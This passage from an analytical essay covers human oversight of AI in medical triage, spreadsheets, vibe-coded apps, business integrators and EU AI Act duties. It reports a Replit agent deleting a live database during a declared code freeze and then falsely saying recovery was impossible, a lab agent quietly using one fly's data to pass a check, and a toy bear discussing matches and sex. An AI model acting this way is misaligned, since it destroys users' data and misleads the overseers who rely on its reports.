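The scoring probably exaggerates these losses. Naming more conditions gives more chances to match the doctors' list, and users named fewer than the models mentioned. The researchers also asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while a user might ask only whether the problem could be stress. The level of care is a fairer comparison because users and models each gave exactly one answer. On that measure, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, a smaller but still substantial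 loss.

### Taking a history

A clinician asks about facts that the patient may not think to mention. If the patient has a bad headache, the clinician would ask how quickly it came on, whether the patient has had one like it before, and whether there is a fever or a stiff neck. Each answer affects the next question. Like a librarian's search interview, this questioning turns a vague request into one that somebody can answer. The clinician can also examine the patient and end with a single instruction, such as "go to the emergency department now", which is harder to misunderstand than a list of possible conditions.

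The trial had no group that consulted a clinician, so it doesn't show how many of the lost answers a clinician would have recovered. But taking a medical history would address the failures in the transcripts. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) concludes that chatbots need to get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant.

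Software can do some of this. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviews patients before an appointment. AMIE uses general Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, but its instructions take it through the stages of a consultation. It keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, asks questions to narrow the list, and repeats back what it has understood so the patient can correct any mistakes.

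At a clinic in Boston, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them kept the appointment. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of these cases and put it first in 56%. In Bean's trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so a model that conducts a proper interview may lose much less information. (AMIE's lists were also longer, with up to seven conditions counted, and the patients had different problems.)

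A doctor watched every chat with AMIE, Google's AI chatbot, and never had to stop one for safety reasons. The doctors made three remarks during the chats, including one to correct AMIE when it placed a patient's past surgery in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

The study provides little evidence about emergencies because clinic staff had already screened them out. It was also small. If three in every 100 chats went dangerously wrong, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

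### Newer models with real users

The models in Bean's trial were among the best available when the researchers collected their data, between August and October 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then and would surely do better on the scenarios without a user, but it is less clear how much better people using them would do.

Tests with simulated patients can't replace tests with people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with an AI model playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They had trouble with different scenarios than people did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the problems real patients have with it.

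*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is a larger study with real users and more recent software. Google offered it to 5,960 US adults through its health app. The study compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that guided users through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and more of the agents' users felt prepared. This is good evidence that guided questions work better than a plain chatbot, but users who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision about whether to go to hospital.

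Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a more direct test by Cotte and colleagues, who found that a specialised AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care. But researchers still need to repeat Bean's trial with the general chatbots of 2026, since those are what most people have on their phones.

### How often ChatGPT Health underrates emergencies

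OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which differed in details such as the patient's race and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. The researchers reported that it underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

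That figure represents 33 of 64 answers about only two conditions. In 28 of the 33, the patient had an asthma attack that repeated inhaler use had not stopped. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care all 128 times. Including those answers would reduce the rate of missed emergencies to 17% (33 of 192), so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

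The prompt also required ChatGPT Health to choose an answer even when it would normally ask a clarifying question. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect typical use and said it had designed the chatbot so that people could add context by asking follow-up questions, according to Advisory Board (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, since real users describe symptoms less completely. Bean's transcripts support both sides, because users left out important facts but some added them later.

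In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often the models underrated the urgency of the four emergency cases behind the original figure.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Emergencies underrated |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
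| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

When the models answered in prose, they typically told the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up in the blood) at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The AI judges usually scored this as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a lettered option, they chose the emergency department every time. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation improved the models' advice, but the researchers withdrew this as a general claim after the fuller test.

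The replication shows that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It doesn't clear ChatGPT Health of missing them, because the product was not available where the researchers worked. They also used only one of the 16 versions of each case. The asthma case without test results remained a problem in every format, although the doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers thought same-day care was appropriate for it.

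Neither study let the patient reply. About 60% of the prose answers in the replication depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A nurse on the phone could wait for a blood sugar reading and then decide. A patient alone with the chatbot has to apply the advice correctly, and people in Bean's trial were bad at this. *CARE-Bench* (2026) warns that ambiguous advice can lead people to delay care or seek it unnecessarily.

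Newer models still differ a lot. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash underrated 8, and Grok 4.1 underrated 11.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a fault in one of ChatGPT Health's software checks, a banner with a crisis line that can appear when a user mentions suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in only four of 14 cases. For one patient, it appeared every time when the message described only symptoms, and never when the message also included normal test results. The dispute over answer formats doesn't obviously affect this finding, because the banner was separate from the four levels of care. A clinician would be very unlikely to stop asking about suicide because a blood test was normal.

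### Doctors who did worse than the model

A clinician who reviews a chatbot's advice may override correct answers as well as wrong ones. If the clinician overrides correct answers often enough, the reviewed advice is worse than the chatbot's advice alone.

Bean and colleagues cite two studies in which doctors seem to have had this problem. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and the AI alone did better than both. In the other, doctors who used a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and the model alone again did best.

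These are good reasons to doubt that a doctor should make the final decision on a model's diagnosis. They are weaker evidence against having a clinician talk to the patient, because the doctors were given X-rays and diagnostic problems with the facts already gathered. Bean's users lost many of the right answers earlier, while the facts were still being gathered.

Some evidence supports combining clinicians and models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The model helped the students, but this comparison can't show whether the students with the model did better than the model would have alone.

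In the AMIE study, the clinic's doctors received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before seeing each patient, so AMIE's output informed many of their decisions. Other doctors, who didn't know which plan came from whom, rated the clinic doctors' diagnoses about as highly as AMIE's and their plans for tests and treatment as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

However, the clinic's doctors also met the patients, and in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read the AI's material. No group of doctors worked without the transcripts, so the doctors' advantage may have come entirely from the appointment. A better test would randomly assign patients to a clinician, a model or both.

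It may also matter whether doctors make their own diagnosis before seeing the chatbot's list. Face examiners and algorithms did best together when each had judged the photos separately. A clinic could copy this by having doctors write down their diagnosis first.

### A year with AI in cancer treatment

Reviewing a machine's work may also make clinicians worse at their own work. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 staff in a hospital system during their first year with software that drafts radiation treatment plans. Although the software is not a chatbot, clinicians still have to approve or change its drafts.

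The software made radiation treatment planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some of the staff felt that their judgement was getting duller. "My intuition is rusting," said one senior radiation oncologist, who used to sense immediately when something was off in a complex plan. A dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the plans, used to draft three or four by hand but now often stopped after one or two because the software's version looked good enough.

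By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the software, and they took longer than they used to.

Most of this evidence is self-reported. The workshop exercise was informal, and the study had no comparison group working without the software. It also doesn't show that any patient came to harm. One hospital administrator asked what exactly the problem was if everything looked good.

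Clinicians' loss of skill would become a problem when the software failed or produced a bad plan for an unusual patient. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators, who lose the skills they need to take over. Experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the software, but some newer staff trusted it even in complex cases. These newer staff may never develop the judgement that their senior colleagues fear losing.

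Without the software, the hospital would also treat fewer patients, because planning would take longer. Some staff found ways to stay in practice while using it. One made at least one plan a week without the software. Another had colleagues form their own view first by guessing what the software would propose, and gave a free coffee for the closest guess.

### Patients with no clinician to ask

A clinician's advantages don't help patients who can't reach a clinician. Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in almost every country. Chatbots are available at any hour, and ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News. Spending one minute on each question would take more than 83,000 clinicians working eight hours a day.

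For someone who would otherwise get no professional advice, the fair comparison is with Bean's control group. Compared with that group, the chatbots of 2024 did not help people choose a level of care and were worse than a search engine for working out what was wrong. Newer chatbots that ask good questions may well pass this test, as the symptom checker in Cotte's study seems to have done.

But many users do have a clinician they could ask. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 survey by the health policy organisation KFF, in which 41% of people who got health information from AI said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. False reassurance could stop some of them from seeing one. Nobody knows how often this happens because research on symptom chatbots has relied largely on what people say they would do, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations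 of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*.

ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases in Ramaswamy's test, usually by suggesting a routine appointment. Where doctors are scarce, patients who followed this advice would take appointments from people who are sicker.

In an invented example, 100 people have worrying symptoms one night and only 30 can reach a clinician, who gives the right advice 90% of the time. If the other 70 decide for themselves and get it right 43% of the time, as in Bean's trial, about 57 of the 100 make the right choice. If a chatbot raises the success rate of those 70 to 60%, the total rises to 69. But if all 100 use the chatbot instead of calling a clinician, the total is only 60. Most of the chatbot's benefit in this example therefore depends on it not drawing people away from clinicians they could have reached.

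## Programmers between office staff and code, from spreadsheets to AI coding tools

A programmer building a program for an office asks about cases that nobody thought to describe. If a payroll manager wants a program that adds up overtime, the programmer needs to know what happens on public holidays and who is allowed to see the salaries. Spreadsheets, which spread with personal computers in the 1980s, let office staff build many calculations without a programmer. AI coding tools now let them build whole apps.

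### Errors in office spreadsheets

Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii, has collected research on spreadsheet errors for many years. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines inspections, mostly by commercial auditors, of 85 working spreadsheets. The inspectors spent several days on each spreadsheet and found errors in 94% of them. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone and got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (Panko and Ordway, 2008) reports a similar error rate from audits of real spreadsheets, in which 5.2% of formulas were wrong.

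Such small error rates matter because formulas feed into one another. If a final figure depends on 100 formulas, and each has an independent 3.9% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 98% (1 − 0.961¹⁰⁰). At an error rate of 1%, it is still 63%.

There are reasons to be careful with the 94%. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) objects that researchers define a significant error in different ways, and that auditors may have seen an unusual sample, such as spreadsheets somebody already suspected. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives a much lower figure of 24% for a larger set of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits in that set used methods that would probably miss most errors.

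We also don't know how many spreadsheets contain errors serious enough to lead a company to a bad decision, though most large ones probably contain an error. One accounting firm counted only errors that changed a final figure by at least 5%, and found them in 91% of the spreadsheets it audited. But two experienced auditors independently gave Panko data suggesting that only about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper".

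### What programming departments did about their own errors

Programmers made mistakes about as often as office staff did. In four large collections of industrial data, Panko found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. But programming departments expected these errors and spent a lot of time looking for them. In a sample of 84 projects that Panko and Ordway cite, testing took 27% to 34% of the work.

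Some of this was execution testing, in which a tester runs the program on inputs with known answers. Departments also inspected code. Several people each read the same 100 or 200 lines alone, looking for errors, and then met to compare what they had found. A single inspector typically finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in a piece of code, while a team finds about 60%, and several rounds of inspection find about 90%. In 1,000 lines with 20 errors, one team inspection would therefore leave about eight and several rounds about two. (The pairs in Skitka's flight simulator did no better than individuals, but they didn't work separately first.)

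Inspection teams also recorded the errors they found, so a department could learn its own error rate. Someone who builds a spreadsheet without testing it gets no such feedback, and may reasonably conclude that it is correct because nobody has complained.

Few companies gave their spreadsheets similar treatment. Panko asked an online audience of about 800 finance professionals how their firms tested the spreadsheets that mattered most for financial reporting. 73% said their firms checked only some of the cells, and only 2% said that several people checked every cell.

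Early software checks did not make up for the lack of a programmer. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) reports that people looking for errors found 54 of 97, while two checking programs flagged these errors in five of 970 opportunities. Staff could also turn checks off. At Rabbit Photo, an Australian company, staff kept typing their own numbers over the formulas in a budget spreadsheet. The company locked the formula cells, but staff unlocked them. It eventually moved to a central program that did not let users overwrite formulas.

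A user who controls a spreadsheet may also control the evidence that others use to check it. John Rusnak, a currency trader at the US bank Allfirst, hid losses that reached $691 million. The bank's back office was supposed to calculate the risk of his trades independently, but he persuaded its staff to use figures from his own computer. The bank discovered the fraud after a back-office supervisor noticed that nobody was confirming Rusnak's trades and found that some were fake.

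### A database deleted during a freeze

In vibe coding, a user describes what an app should do and an AI agent writes the code. The agent may also set up the database and help put the app online. The user can have a working app within hours without reading any of the code, and without anyone considering who should be able to see sensitive data such as salaries.

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, tried building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit in July 2025. He knew the industry well but was working without a developer. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

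The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to return an app to an earlier state. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

Programmers normally keep the development database separate from the live one and experiment there, so that a bad command destroys only test data. Without this separation, Replit's agent was working directly on the live data, and SaaStr's team had not realised there was only one database. Even if the agent had asked Lemkin to approve the deletion, that might not have saved the data, since he could have believed he was approving the removal of test records.

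The freeze was also only a request. An engineer would usually enforce a freeze by removing permission to make changes, which works whether or not anyone follows instructions.

Replit responded by separating the databases. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, although for most apps it can read a copy. This is a hard limit, like the ones that stopped most of Citigroup's mistaken order. But changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If a user has renamed a column and doesn't confirm that the change is a rename, the software deletes the column's data. A database engineer would recognise that this confirmation is important, but a first-time builder may not.

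### Private data in public apps

Lovable is another company whose AI builds apps from descriptions. In March 2025, Matt Palmer looked at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By editing a request his browser sent to the site's database, he could download the whole user table, including about 500 email addresses. He then ran a script on 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase. Palmer (2025) reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that 170 of them, about 10%, had the same kind of weakness. Some exposed payment details, phone numbers or the keys to other services.

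Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, so he had an interest in the result, but an engineer at another company independently found the same problem. The script looked only at home pages, so it could have missed weaknesses elsewhere in the apps.

These apps lacked working row-level security, the database rules that control who can see or change each record. Without them, an app may show each customer only their own orders while the database returns everyone's orders to anybody who queries it directly. A professional developer would normally set the rules and then test them by logging out and trying to read someone else's data, but this doesn't always happen. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, yet two months after the first report Palmer could still add a record to its database marking him as having paid.

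Lovable added a security scanner in April 2025, but according to Palmer it checked only whether an app had any rules, not whether they worked. A rule that let everybody in would have passed. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, Lovable also disputed the official record of the vulnerability, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Many customers had never heard of the rules they were responsible for, though their acceptance of responsibility may settle who is liable.

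The current checks are much better. Lovable (2026) describes an automatic scan before publishing that takes 10 to 15 seconds and checks for missing or faulty database rules. A deeper AI review reads all of the app's code in two to four minutes, but users generally have to start it themselves. If the automatic scan finds a critical problem, the user can ask Lovable to fix it or publish anyway. A company's administrators can remove the option to publish anyway. People building alone, who are the least able to judge the warning, have no administrator and can still dismiss it.

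The quick scan can also miss faults in an app's own logic. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app whose reversed login check blocked logged-in users and gave strangers full access. The fault exposed 18,697 user records. The researcher who found it reported it to Lovable, which closed his ticket without replying.

Even careful users cannot catch every failure by checking their own apps. The Stack reported that Lovable admitted in April 2026 to accidentally making users' chats with its AI public, including any passwords they had pasted in.

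The problem extends beyond one company. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with four such tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Replit and another toolmaker, Base44, replied that a public app is not in itself a security flaw, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Both points are fair, but some tools made new apps public unless the user changed a setting. An office worker can easily miss that setting, and the company's IT department can't correct it if it doesn't know the app exists.

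### Code that works and code that is secure

Suppose a user asks for a program that unpacks compressed files into a folder, and it works on every file the user tries. The program is still insecure if an attacker can make a compressed file that writes outside the folder and replaces part of the system. The user can't discover this through normal use.

Researchers therefore test the two properties separately. They ask an agent for a feature without mentioning security, run ordinary tests on the result, and then attack it. The table compares two such studies.

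| | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 186 | 450 |
| Code that worked | 57% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 73.6% to 91.3% (six models) |
| Code that worked and was secure | 11.8% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 25.1% (Claude Fable 5, the best of the six) |

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found security holes in almost four in five of the working solutions. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, though not the releases that followed them. The models had become very good at writing code that works, but still only about a quarter of their attempts were both functional and secure.

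Both studies used tasks based on real vulnerabilities, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured difficult ones, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written software is insecure. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first written insecurely. Those programmers' own first versions would have scored zero, so the figures don't show that AI is worse at security than people are. The two sets of tasks are also too different for the rise from 11.8% to 25.1% to measure progress.

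Wu, Ge and colleagues found that models almost never secured code when security depended on a policy that nobody had stated, such as who may read which records. Agents that took more steps didn't produce more secure code. A programmer would have had to ask what the policy was. The agents in these tests had no human to ask, but vibe coders often don't know that they need to specify a policy.

Agents can also overlook requirements they could have worked out. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents producing insecure code were less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden security requirements, and that further training can improve this.

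When Zhao and colleagues had coding agents first identify the likely security weakness, or told them what it was, the code became more secure, but the share that worked fell by about seven percentage points. It may be better to review the code for security holes separately, after the agent finishes the feature, and then rerun the ordinary tests.

AI is already useful for that review. In 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error that the project's developers and automated tests had missed in a development version of SQLite, a very widely used database program. Lovable's users can connect a service whose AI agents attack the running app. The service reports a weakness only after an attack has succeeded, so it should produce few false alarms. It is much better than the spreadsheet checkers of 2010, though Lovable still suggests a review by a security professional for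 apps that handle sensitive data.

### When the user is the only overseer

A programming department had different people write code, inspect it and approve its release. Someone working alone with an agent has to do all the checking while also doing their own job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents are badly designed for this.

Users who have approved many harmless requests from an agent may stop paying attention to new ones, a problem called approval fatigue. Adding more approval steps can therefore make each one less effective. A hard limit helps by leaving users fewer decisions to make. For example, users of Replit's current system don't have to decide whether the agent may delete live records directly.

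Users also take shortcuts when they do pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan is quick to read, but the agent may change course when a command fails, or carry out a sensible step in the wrong way. A user who approved a plan to "clean up the test data" would not learn from it which database the agent was connected to.

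The same developers tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program. Tests only cover the cases somebody thought of, and if the agent wrote both the tests and the code, they may contain the same misunderstanding. Code that passes its tests can also be insecure. In the security studies, most of the working code was open to attack.

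Reading all the code is not a realistic alternative. In the largest tasks that Wu, Ge and colleagues set, the original code averaged 4,120 lines. In one study that Panko and Ordway cite, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200. At the slower speed, one person would need about 82 hours to read 4,120 lines, far longer than an agent needs to write them, and a proper inspection would need a team. Developers who stop writing code may also get worse at reviewing it, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

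### A fruit fly that stood in for the group

*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study for the research institute Data & Society, found that expertise helps a lot. They observed a computational biology laboratory whose scientists were testing how well agents did ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

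The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right answer to pass the automatic check. When the scientists examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With a different fly, the same procedure could have given a badly wrong answer.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Some programming languages number the first item in a list 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between two such languages without adjusting for the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible.

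The lead researcher checked for bigger mistakes by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something was wrong with the data. The check takes seconds, but it only works for someone who knows how flies walk, and it would not reveal a shift of one frame.

The full record of an agent's work is harder to use. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that answered a question about which US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, and most people would rather look up the birthplaces themselves.

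Users can try to prevent mistakes by giving more detailed instructions, but the lab's scientists disagreed about how detailed these should be. With short instructions, the agent had to guess more of the method, and in one small trial it did slightly worse. Long instructions cost more to run and left the scientists doing much of the thinking they had hoped to delegate. A good programmer partly avoids this dilemma by asking about the few points that matter and deciding the rest alone.

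This evidence comes from a few episodes in one laboratory, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues' paper argues from other people's studies, and Samir Passi worked on both publications. But the fly case still clearly shows the risk of relying on output checks. The scientists caught the error because they were studying the agent's method. Somebody who only wanted the answer would have had a passing result and little reason to look further.

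### Tools that nobody would have commissioned

Comparing a vibe-coded app with one from a programming department is often unfair, because no department would have built the vibe-coded app. The exposed apps that Red Access found included a planner for a couple's holiday in Belgium, which nobody would hire a programmer to build. If it adds up the hotel bill incorrectly, the couple will probably notice and no one else will suffer, so ten hours of code inspection would not be worthwhile.

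The same is true of a lot of office work. A manager might want a page that sorts the team's holiday requests, or a spreadsheet for comparing three suppliers. The choice is usually between an imperfect tool and no tool. Panko and Ordway, who take errors seriously, add that building a spreadsheet may be the best way to understand a problem, because the builder runs into questions they hadn't thought of. They suggest treating such a spreadsheet as a prototype and building the real system from scratch. After losing its database, SaaStr still recommended vibe coding for prototypes and non-critical apps.

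This is a good argument for leaving most small tools alone, but their stakes can change without anyone deciding that they should. The supplier spreadsheet becomes part of the annual budget, or the holiday request page gains a column for medical leave. Even the Belgian holiday planner was riskier than it looked, because it showed strangers which hotel the couple had booked.

A reasonable rule would require review once a tool holds other people's data, moves money or changes records that nobody can restore. Until then, simple defaults such as private apps, automatic backups and no access to live company data would prevent much of the harm. Users may not notice when their tool starts to need review, but the platform can sometimes detect it. Lovable's most expensive type of plan, for businesses, already shows administrators which public apps contain personal data, and a similar check could prompt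 a user working alone to get a review before publishing.

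## Businesses and prompt writers that build products on AI models

Most people who use an AI assistant at a shop, bank or clinic have a business between them and the model, unlike someone who builds an app alone with an AI coding tool and has no programmer to ask. This business, the integrator, has to prevent most mistakes in advance through the instructions it writes, the data and tools it connects, and its choice of who can use the assistant.

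### What the integrator controls

Suppose a furniture shop has an assistant on its website, and a customer asks whether she can return a sofa after 40 days. The shop's software puts the system prompt, which contains the shop's standing instructions to the model, before her question. It may also look up the returns policy and add it before sending everything to the model company. The model generates either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that issues refunds. The shop's software controls whether the tool runs, shows her the answer and saves a copy.

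The shop chose every part of this product except the model. Lawfare notes that researchers tend to agree that system prompts can meaningfully affect a model's behaviour. But the model may not follow its prompt, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze. If the prompt sets a $100 limit on refunds, a persistent customer may persuade the model to exceed it, but a refund tool that rejects larger amounts will still enforce the limit. The data matters as much. If the shop connects an outdated returns policy from two years ago, even a perfect model will give the customer the wrong answer.

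Integrators also know things about their users that the model company doesn't. A toymaker knows it sells to children, while the model company may see only text that an adult could have written. A bank has already checked its customers' identities. An integrator can use this knowledge to turn people away or give a 12-year-old a more limited product.

After something goes wrong, the integrator has the customer's complaint and, if it kept logs, the conversation. It needs both because, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, different inputs to an AI system can lead to the same output, so the output alone often doesn't show where a fault began. The wrong answer about the sofa could have come from the old policy, a badly worded prompt or the model itself. A log that includes the prompt and the documents can usually narrow down the cause.

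### Rules from the model companies

Anthropic calls the businesses that build on its models "operators". (EU law uses the word more broadly, for almost every business that makes, sells or uses an AI system.)

An integrator has to accept the model company's rules to get access to a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans some uses, including fraud, weapons design and facial recognition to track people without their consent. It makes businesses responsible for what their agents do through connected tools, and requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

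The strictest conditions apply to advice and decisions in eleven areas, including medicine, law, credit, hiring and housing. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved. Some favorable decisions are exempt from review, so an insurer can let the model approve a claim in full without review, but not reject one. If a model controls dangerous equipment, something other than the model has to enforce limits on speed, force or dose.

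A start-up that builds a symptom checker on Claude would therefore have to put a clinician between the chatbot and the patient. This requirement seems aimed at businesses that give advice to others, and it is less clear what it requires of a patient who asks Claude about symptoms directly. General information about how a condition or treatment works is exempt in either case.

These rules are hard to enforce. Anthropic says it monitors use and can limit or suspend an account. It can see that a model drafted a letter about an eviction, but will have a much harder time telling whether a lawyer read the letter properly, skimmed it or never opened it.

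### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system in their work. An integrator can be either or both. For example, a company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model and sells it is the tool's provider, and an employer that uses it to sort applicants is a deployer.

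The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, notice odd behaviour, override an output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and report serious incidents.

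Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the split of this responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching students in Skitka's study about automation bias reduced only some of their errors.

For remote biometric identification, which includes some facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies from this requirement as disproportionate. These agencies make arrests, and wrongful arrests after false matches are the clearest reason to require a second examiner.

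These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, proposed in 2025 and adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Applies from | Rule |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First banned practices; staff training in AI |
| August 2, 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
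| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The same amendment relaxed the training rule. Businesses must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The December 2026 ban also covers systems that nobody intended for such images, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation's examples of safeguards include careful prompt design, filters, restrictions on use and ways to report abuse, most of which an integrator controls.

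An integrator can take on a provider's duties without noticing. Under the EU's AI Act, a business that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, for example by using it to rank job applicants, becomes that system's provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be made high-risk. A line in the terms of service may therefore leave the integrator responsible for the system without this help. However, the Act separately requires the new provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and access the new provider needs. As of June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on how to share these responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

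The Act accepts a human intermediary instead of a warning in two cases. The chatbot rule applies only when the AI communicates with someone directly, so it doesn't cover an employee who reads out the AI's answer over the phone. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance. The European Commission adds that a spell-check doesn't count as review. That distinction is sensible, but businesses will have to be able to show that their review covered the substance. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need a named reviewer, a rule for when that person steps in and a record of what happened.

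### The teddy bear that discussed matches

Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025, the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a US consumer organisation, reported on tests of four AI toys. Kumma had explained how to find and light matches, according to Michigan Public (2025). When the researchers mentioned "kink", it explained the subject and asked about their sexual preferences. AFP reports that it became more graphic in conversations of up to an hour.

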